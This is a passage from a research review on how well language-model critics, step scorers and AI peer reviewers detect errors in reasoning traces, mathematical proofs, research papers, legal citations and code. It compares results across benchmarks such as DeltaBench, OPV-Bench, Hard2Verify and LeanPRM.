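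Some critics also evaluated traces they had generated. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces, and QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also scored lower on their own. This may have lowered DeepSeek-R1's overall score, but it can't explain the low scores of o1-preview and o1-mini, which generated none of the traces.

### How the threshold changed the step scorers' results

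The step scorers' place in the ranking depends on how the team turned their scores into verdicts. A threshold from a benchmark of short solutions might not suit traces, so the team set one for each scorer from its own scores on DeltaBench:

t = μ − σ

Here μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. A section counted as flawed if its score was below t. For example, a scorer with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would flag sections that scored below 0.6.

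The team also tried a threshold at the lowest 5% of scores. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 29.2 to 46.5, above every critic in the main results, and raised the share of flawed sections it caught from 30% to 74%. Flagging only one section in 20 could not catch that many, so the team probably applied the 5% cut to the smaller steps within sections.

He and colleagues consider the higher scores an overestimate because the rule forces a scorer to call a fixed proportion of the text wrong. However, the main threshold also comes from the scores on the test traces and also assumes that unusually low scores indicate errors. Neither rule measures how well a scorer would do with a threshold chosen in advance using other traces.

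A measure without a threshold better shows what the scorers could detect. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave its lowest score to a flawed section in 49% of the traces. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B did so in 32%, although its macro-F1 under the main threshold was only 2.2, so its scores evidently contained useful information that the threshold discarded. Trace length also affected the scorers less than it affected the critics, which the team attributes to the scorers judging sections in sequence instead of processing the whole trace at once.

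### Errors of strategy

Most critics on DeltaBench were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors, where the reasoning model chooses an unsuitable approach. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors.

A critic can often find a calculation error by repeating one operation. But to recognise a bad strategy, it may need to know that an approach can't work, or that a much better one exists, before the trace shows this. Suppose a model starts the cosine problem by testing whole numbers in turn. Its calculations could all be right, and it would eventually find 152. Whether this counts as a strategy error depends on what the problem allows and how much wasted work the marker will tolerate.

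Steps in a reasoning trace are harder to judge because a model may deliberately try a doubtful approach and drop it if it fails. *AgentProcessBench* reports a similar difficulty with tool-using agents, where language models acting as critics were biased towards approving steps and had trouble telling errors from neutral exploratory steps.

### Later results on traces

*SPC* (2025) retested several critics on DeltaBench in April 2025 with a simpler task. The critic saw the problem and the trace up to and including one step, and judged only whether that step was correct. Half the steps were flawed, so a critic that guessed would average 50. The table also gives results from the same kind of test on ProcessBench for comparison.

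| Critic (April 2025) | Kind | DeltaBench: flawed steps caught | DeltaBench: sound steps accepted | DeltaBench: average | ProcessBench: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 57.9 | 42.0 | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | 67.6 | 21.8 | 44.7 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning-trained | 46.9 | 54.9 | 50.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Step scorer | 26.8 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 69.7 |
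| SPC, 7 billion parameters | Chat, then trained as a critic | 52.8 | 68.2 | 60.5 | 77.7 |

The reversal disappears on this task, but only because neither GPT-4o nor the small reasoning-trained model did better than guessing. Having to list every error therefore can't be the only source of difficulty. The two chat models objected to more than half of the correct steps, which supports the idea that a tendency to object can raise a model's score on the original benchmark. GPT-4-turbo was not in this test, so it's unclear how much of its lead came from the same tendency.

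The critic that did best, SPC, learned by playing against a "sneaky generator", a model that rewrote a correct step to contain a subtle error. SPC had to detect the error. A rewritten step counted as flawed only if another model could solve the problem at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. SPC earned a reward for a correct verdict, and the generator earned one for a real error that SPC missed. This training raised SPC's average on DeltaBench from 54.9 to 60.5, although it used only short solutions.

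Two other findings confirm that long traces remained difficult to check. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) reports that an ordinary language-model judge failed on DeltaBench. A method that tests whether each step follows from the text before it also failed, and struggled with very long chains. In August 2026, *Reasoning Jury* reported that a panel of gpt-oss-120b critics, who work independently before a second phase, beat frontier models by up to 12 points at finding defects in long traces. The result suggests that even the strongest single critics were missing defects that a weaker model could find with a better procedure.

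The choice of prompt may matter even more. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Sentence-level error detection on DeltaBench CoT Diagnosis 1.0 (test)* lists two results for GPT-5 from March 2026. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 47.0 with a prompt taken from another benchmark and 4.4 with DeltaBench's own prompt. These figures are weak evidence because the page does not describe the experiment, and they can't be compared with the scores for sections because they apply to single sentences. But if changing the prompt can have an effect close to this size, the 2025 ranking may partly reflect how well each model handled one particular prompt.

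No published study appears to have compared recent chat models and recent reasoning-trained models on DeltaBench under the same conditions, so it is unknown whether the reversal persists. It is safest to treat the reversal as a finding about models from early 2025, tested with one prompt and a scoring rule that gave little weight to accepting sound work. The evidence that traces are hard to check is stronger, because several studies found this using different methods.

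### Checking a summary of the trace

Wu and colleagues' method, OPV, avoids much of this difficulty by having a chat model first rewrite the trace as a short, ordered solution. The critic gets this solution instead of the trace and looks for the first wrong step. For the cosine trace, the rewritten solution would keep steps 0, 3 and 4 and leave out the withdrawn claim. "First error" then has its usual meaning again, and the critic has far less to read.

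The short solutions also made it practical to collect expert labels on a large scale. The team gathered more than 40,000 annotations over several rounds, choosing most of the solutions by how much the current critic disagreed with itself. It ran the critic several times on each solution and calculated:

consistency = (number of runs that gave the most common verdict) / (total number of runs)

Suppose that out of eight runs, three accept a solution, three place the error in step 2 and two place it in step 3. The consistency is 3/8, or 0.375. A solution counted as uncertain if its consistency was below 0.25 in the first round or below 0.5 in the second, so this one would have counted only in the second. About 80% of the solutions sent to the experts were uncertain. For the rest, the critic's runs mostly agreed, and including them let the experts also correct its confident mistakes.

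After each round, the team trained the critic on critiques whose verdicts matched the experts' labels. It also used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on how close the critic came to the right step:

- A critic that accepted a flawed solution or rejected a sound one received −1.
- Otherwise it received λᵈ, where d is the distance between the step it named and the right one, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

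With λ = 0.5, a critic would earn a reward of 1 for picking the step with the error and 0.25 for missing it by two steps. A critic that correctly rejects a solution is rewarded even if it picks the wrong step, so it can still learn when the exact position is hard to find.

The main result from December 2025 is that OPV-32B reached an F1 of 83.1 on OPV-Bench, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model from Alibaba. Neither model saw a reference answer. These scores count any rejection of a flawed solution as correct. When the critic also had to identify the exact step that was wrong, the scores fell to 74.7 and 67.3.

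OPV-32B scored 7.6 points higher than its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at detecting that a solution was flawed, and 3.6 points higher when it had to name the exact step. The reward may have contributed to the difference between these gains, because it penalised a wrong overall verdict far more than placing an error at the wrong step. The gains took several rounds to appear. After the first stage of training, OPV-32B scored 75.4 at detection, no better than the base model's 75.5.

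OPV-32B's lead may partly reflect its training data, which came from the same process as OPV-Bench, with the same kind of summaries and the same tolerance for small gaps. Qwen3-Max-Preview was only given a prompt. On ProcessBench, OPV-32B scored 3 points below Qwen3-Max-Preview at identifying the exact step containing the error. The benchmark results also don't show how much the summaries helped, because every critic judged finished solutions rather than the original traces.

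The critic was still useful for choosing answers. The team had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write 64 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem and had OPV-32B check every solution 64 times. Weighting each answer by how often its solutions passed gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for choosing the most common answer. The difference is about two problems out of 30, and the method required 4,096 critiques per problem.

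### What a summary can hide

A summary can introduce an error that the trace did not contain. Experts reviewed 50 solutions that OPV-32B had rejected in a public training set and found six mistaken rejections, two of them caused by poor summaries. In those two cases the reasoning was correct, but the summary, which the original model had written after its own trace, left gaps in it. Wu and colleagues had already decided against using such summaries in their training data because they left out crucial steps, even with better prompts. They had DeepSeek-V3 write new ones instead.

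The opposite mistake, in which the summary repairs a faulty argument, is harder to notice. The instructions require DeepSeek-V3 to leave no logical gaps but to add nothing that is missing from the original. If the trace has a gap, the model can't do both. The instructions also call the text a "standard solution", which might lead the model to treat it as correct. Because the critic and the human annotators judge the same summary, neither would see an error that it removes.

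Suppose a model solves the cosine problem by trying numbers until it finds that 152 works, without showing why. A faithful summary would report the search. A summary that filled the gap might derive 152 from cos θ = cos(360° − θ), and the critic would correctly accept an argument that the original model never made. This would do little harm if a user only wanted a valid solution, but a developer who used the verdict as a reward would reinforce the guess.

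The team does not report how often DeepSeek-V3 repaired errors in this way. One could measure this by having experts mark a sample of traces and their summaries separately, then comparing the verdicts. Until someone does, finding no errors in a summary is evidence that the summary is sound, but somewhat weaker evidence that the trace is.

### Keeping the trace but reducing what the critic reads

The maps of traces could also make checking easier. To judge whether a statement was valid, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the earlier statements linked to it. They recommend following these links to see which errors affect the final answer. A map of the cosine trace would show that step 1 leads to the objection in step 2 but not to the answer in step 4.

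Unlike a summary, this method preserves the original wording, including the mistakes, but the links also have to be right. When a person and a language model mapped the same traces independently, the model's links reached an F1 of only 0.65. Agreement was 0.87 when people started from the model's map and corrected it, though people working this way can easily leave a doubtful link in place. A missing link could hide a premise from the critic and cause a false alarm, or make a harmful error look harmless. Mapping was also expensive because the team used a large commercial model and asked it about one statement at a time.

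### Step scorers for self-correcting traces

Step scorers can also learn to handle corrections, but those trained on short solutions often misjudge them. *Beyond the First Error* tested three scorers on two sets of solutions with right final answers. Solutions in one set had no errors, while those in the other had mistakes that the model later corrected. The figures are the percentage of solutions each scorer judged correct.

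| Step scorer (2025) | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 |

Whether the second column shows a fault depends on what the scorer is used for. A scorer that rejects a solution because of an early mistake is following the rule it learned from its training data. But a developer who used Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B to select traces would discard nearly three-quarters of those in which the model had recovered from a mistake.

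The proposed remedy is to label the steps after an error too. Repairs and sound new starts count as correct, while a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as flawed. If the model in the cosine trace had ignored the sign and then used n = 28 in another calculation, that step would count as flawed even if its arithmetic was right.

A reasoning-trained model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million labelled samples, which the team used to train a 7-billion-parameter scorer. Labels from continuations would have been less suitable, because a self-correcting model often recovers from a false step. When two models continued the same 1,000 solutions, their labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps with continuations also took some 23,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

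The new scorer reached an F1 of 82.8 on steps from 800 self-correcting solutions, compared with 76.8 for the next best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This F1 treats correct steps as the positives, which favours lenient scorers. A scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data still scored 75.8, even though it approved most of the flawed steps along with over 99% of the correct ones. The new scorer's advantage is clearer in its precision. Of the steps it approved, 85% were correct, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It achieved this by being stricter, which also meant that it approved fewer of the correct steps, 81% compared with 97%.

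The test probably favours the new scorer somewhat, because the test's labels follow the same two rules as that scorer's training data, while the other scorers had learned different conventions. Choosing among 64 solutions is a more neutral test, since only the final answer counts. The new scorer picked a correct answer for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, almost 4 points more than the next best scorer. On AIME 2024 it got 26.7%, the same as Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which had done worst on corrected errors. The solutions all came from a small model that had learned the style of long traces from about 2,000 examples, so the results may not apply to the much longer traces of the strongest reasoning models.

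## Which errors strong reasoning critics still miss

Strong critics now catch most outright contradictions. They do worse when a solution leaves something out, such as a case, a justification or a condition, because every sentence in it may still be true. They also miss some small changes to formulas and some false claims that they can't check from the text alone.

### A claim proved at one point and used everywhere

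In one Hard2Verify solution to problem A6 from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about an equation but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that the equation was not a polynomial identity, so the coefficients on the two sides did not have to match.

In a simpler example of the mistake, x² + 1 and 2x both equal 2 when x = 1, but they have different coefficients and differ everywhere else. A critic that checks only the calculation at x = 1 will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, it must also check whether the proof later relies on more than the calculation established. Pandit and colleagues report that Seed-OSS-36B approved the step in the shortlist solution without mentioning the generalisation.

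Barkallah and colleagues describe a similar error in a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this result to conclude that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The critic caught the error when the proof was checked as self-contained claims, which put the two statements side by side.

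### A missing case

Problem A1 from the 2024 shortlist is to find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. The brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers, so a proof must rule out all other numbers.

In its proof, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote α as m + β, where m is an integer and β is a fraction. It considered odd m with β of at least 2/3, but the annotators found that it had ignored even m with β between 0 and 1/3. For example, 2.2 falls in the missing case. It fails the condition, because for n = 5 the sum is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 11 = 31, but the proof never shows that numbers like it fail.

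Seed-OSS-36B also approved this step. To find the gap, the critic has to list the possible cases itself and check that the proof covers them. Re-solving the problem and comparing answers would not expose the gap, because the proof's conclusion that the other numbers can be ruled out is correct.

Seed-OSS-36B was a mid-ranked critic, so these two examples don't show what the best critics miss. GPT-5 flagged 94% of the flawed solutions in the same benchmark and may well have caught both.

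### Missing justifications

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared omissions directly with other errors, though in moral judgement rather than mathematics. The team used 400 scenarios, each with an image, a short text and a label marking the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step explanations. The team checked these for errors, then left some unchanged and edited the others to contain an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail.

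For example, an image might show a car in a space reserved for disabled drivers, with the explanation that parking there is wrong because the car has no permit. Errors in this explanation might include leaving out the permit (an omission), later stating that the car has one (a contradiction), and mentioning a wheelchair user who isn't in the picture (an invented detail).

The original study dates from November 2025, and a later version covers six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to detect whether each explanation contained an error and, if so, classify it. The team also asked 800 people whether an explanation contained an error, and ran a smaller test with five separate model calls per explanation.

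| Kind of error | Catch rate, six models | Catch rate, repeated calls | Catch rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30–68% | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 70–94% | 100% | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 50–88% | 95.6% | 66.3% |

In the repeated test, 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five calls, so repeating the same prompt again would not have helped much. Critics caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt but 79% with one that described the kinds of error, with a 20% false-alarm rate in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the catch rate to 90% but the false-alarm rate to 50%. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from critics not looking for omissions, though looking harder eventually leads them to object to sound explanations.

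These rates may not carry over to proofs. No explanation states every premise, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing steps too obvious to mention.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared a cheaper completeness checker with GPT-5.4 on mathematics and manually reviewed the 17 solutions on which they disagreed. GPT-5.4 was right about 13 of them. In ten cases, the cheaper checker had accepted a solution that left out an important step. The stronger model evidently catches some omissions that a weaker one misses, but this comparison can't reveal omissions that both missed.

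### Repeating the argument or repairing it

Naik and colleagues designed their prompts to prevent two habits that help explain why critics accept flawed proofs. They illustrate both with gpt-oss-120b and report that they were prevalent across the models studied, but do not say how often each occurred.

In the first case, the critic repeats the flawed argument and approves it. The team's example is a proof that combines inequalities in an invalid way. A simpler version of the mistake is to subtract c < d from a < b and conclude that a − c < b − d. With 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, this gives the false result 1 < −3. A critic that writes "subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the claimed result" has restated the step without testing it.

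In the second kind of error, the critic supplies a missing argument and gives the author credit for it. Naik and colleagues show this with a proof that has an incomplete case analysis. In the 2024 shortlist problem, a critic might notice that the proof doesn't cover 2.2, correctly work out why numbers like it fail, and then wrongly accept the proof. Strong problem-solving ability doesn't prevent this mistake and might make it easier, because a better solver can fill more gaps.

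The team's repair prompt uses this second habit as a check. The critic acts as an editor and identifies, for each step, what would have to change if the step were wrong. It must reject the proof if it can name specific changes the proof needs, such as another case, an extra hypothesis or a different inequality, and accept it only if no repairs are necessary. For the shortlist solution, the critic would have to list the missing branch as an addition, which would show that the original proof was incomplete. In the team's example, this prompt led gpt-oss-120b to report the gap it had previously filled.

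The paper describes the rule as rejecting proofs that need non-trivial repairs, but the prompt does not define how large a repair has to be. A strict critic could therefore reject a good proof for lacking one explanatory sentence. The prompt also does little to help a critic that accepts an invalid inequality, since that critic will find nothing to repair. A different prompt caught that error by making the critic identify the premises of each claim and check whether the conclusion follows.

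### Errors noticed but not reported

A critic might also detect an error internally without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in models that were solving problems. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then correctly answered $18.

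In 55% to 78% of the GSM8K runs, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of runs. One possible explanation is that they ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again when writing the answer. In a test of this explanation, the question was hidden after the mistake, and the models still recovered in some runs without openly correcting it.

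The models rarely recovered silently from their own mistakes. Based on the published percentages, at most about 11% of reasoning with such mistakes led to a right answer. A planted slip in simple arithmetic may be much easier to detect than a natural error, so the experiment is weak evidence that critics detect many of the errors they don't report.

In a second experiment, more relevant to criticism, Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations during silent recoveries and during ordinary correct runs. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it judged ProcessBench solutions, its accuracy on flawed solutions rose by about 5%. Subtracting the difference lowered accuracy.

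In one example from another benchmark, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had to check a calculation containing 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. It approved the sum, then rechecked it and made the same mistake. With the adjustment, it found the correct total, 29. The adjustment may also make models more likely to object in general, since Qwen3-4B accepted slightly fewer sound solutions with it.

### Errors in research papers

Research papers contain kinds of error that short mathematical solutions do not. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included flipped signs in formulas, numbers that differed between the abstract and the main text, and citations that reversed another paper's conclusion.

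The table shows catch rates with detailed reviewing instructions. In each cell, the first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines several models with code, computer algebra and retrieval of the cited papers.

| Critic (November 2026) | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
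| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 / 26.7 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 45.2 / 62.2 | 35.6 / 57.8 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, because a critic often can't tell whether a paper describes a source correctly without reading the source. Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, did much better than the other critics on astrophysics citations. Optional access was not enough, since Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, could download the cited papers but never did. Retrieval made little difference in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

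The team also ran the critics on unchanged copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false, but this is a share of objections, so it isn't comparable with the false-alarm rates reported elsewhere for sound solutions. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Skepthical's own mathematics module made these judgements, so they may also contain errors.

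For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best system used GPT-5.5 to review each paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. It caught only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers, compared with 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, 83.3% of false claims and 70.0% of reasoning errors.

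That last figure is well below GPT-5.5's results for mathematics in the other study. Nguyen and colleagues ran every model without its reasoning mode, which could explain part of the difference, since finding a flipped sign often requires redoing a calculation. The papers and planted errors also differed between the studies. When the team checked 40 planted errors by hand, two were not errors and five were ambiguous, mostly changes to numbers or empirical claims.

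False alarms also bothered the system's users. They downvoted 283 comments in a public version running Claude Opus 4.6, and a language model classified 109 of these as false alarms. Only 2.5% of all comments received a vote, so the overall false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Information missing from papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for current models, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting necessary information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

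One paper no longer included its statements about preregistration and about whether it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without them, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only favourable results. No system mentioned the omission. As in the shortlist problem, detecting it requires knowing what should have been included.

Litvak also ran two models with and without high reasoning effort:

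| Critic (2026) | Errors caught, without → with high reasoning | Comments made, without → with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60 → 56 | 421 → 278 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 → 71 | 704 → 512 |

The test shows no clear effect of reasoning on the number of errors caught, since the gaps were only a few errors and Litvak warns against reading much into differences that small. Both models made far fewer comments when they reasoned, which could mean fewer false alarms. But Litvak did not check whether comments that didn't match the test's errors were right, and some may have identified real problems in the original papers.

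Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of these natural errors, even with eight runs per paper. It is a small model, so a stronger critic would probably miss fewer.

### Legal citations and code

A test of legal citations comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 both without reasoning and with high reasoning effort. In the hard examples, the citation named the right court decision but pointed to the wrong passage. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of these errors in court opinions, up from 48.5%, and 82.0% in legal briefs, up from 64.0%.

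Critics in that study often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic as the claim, even when it did not support the claim. This resembles filling a gap in a proof, because the critic treats related material as the missing support. Models that caught more errors generally also raised more false alarms.

In code review, the evidence for a defect can be spread over several rounds of comments and revisions, so a critic may need to check whether the author resolved an earlier objection as well as read the latest version of the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on such reviews. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best in most programming languages, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 objected too rarely and missed many defects. Two existing review tools also caught few of the defects.

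### Gaps that newer models have narrowed

Newer models catch most simple errors. Litvak's first set of planted mistakes was no longer a useful test, and models caught nearly all legal citations that named the wrong case.

Progress on difficult proofs is less even. When judging whole solutions in Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 had a balanced accuracy of 78.2% in 2025, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured 83.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.5%, below the 89.7% that GPT-5 scored a year earlier. The 2025 and 2026 studies used different prompts and settings, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is a worse critic than GPT-5.

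Training can help smaller critics catch missing justifications. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their LeanPRM data, in which the most common error is an unjustified assumption, such as asserting without argument that an operation leaves an element x unchanged. The trained critic reached 72.8% on Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1% for the same model trained on PRM800K. Both scored well below the commercial models.

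### Missed errors and disputed labels

Four of the newest critics, GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1), all mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs in LeanPRM's test set. Given their overall accuracy, we would expect all four to share fewer than one mistake if their mistakes were independent.

The 26 proofs could reveal shared blind spots, but some of their labels may be wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review steps that their method had marked as flawed. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps correct and justified. The team thinks most of these steps were sound and their formal versions had failed in Lean for technical reasons. But Claude Opus 5 was also one of the four critics tested, so it may have missed real errors in this review for the same reasons it missed them in the test.

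Other disagreements concern how much detail a proof needs. The missing branch in the 2024 shortlist solution is a clear gap. The annotators also objected that the solution used a standard theorem without specifying the necessary estimate and the choice of n, which a more lenient grader might have accepted. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* found the opposite problem with two solutions. Its completeness checker rejected them for reusing an argument without spelling out the analogy, but manual reviewers considered that a valid way to write a proof.

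The choice of labels can greatly change the apparent number of false alarms in code review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculated the share of rejected programs that would actually be correct. If π is the share of all programs that are flawed, f is the false-alarm rate and c is the catch rate, the formula is:

share of rejections that are mistaken = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πc]

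With 10% of programs flawed, 34.7% of the critics' rejections were of correct programs under one set of correctness labels, and 59.2% were under another. These figures imply that the critics rejected correct programs about 6% as often as flawed ones under the first set and 16% as often under the second. The verdicts were also not fully stable, as a second review changed 28 of the 167 rejections of programs labelled correct to acceptances.

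A critic tested against a list of known bugs can find a real bug that isn't on the list. *PROBE* (2026) reports that leading coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix, so it separately measures how many listed bugs an agent finds and how many of its reports are valid. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has one known defect per case and counts other useful comments separately. A critic with a low catch rate on such a test missed many of the listed bugs, but it may have found others that the maintainers missed.
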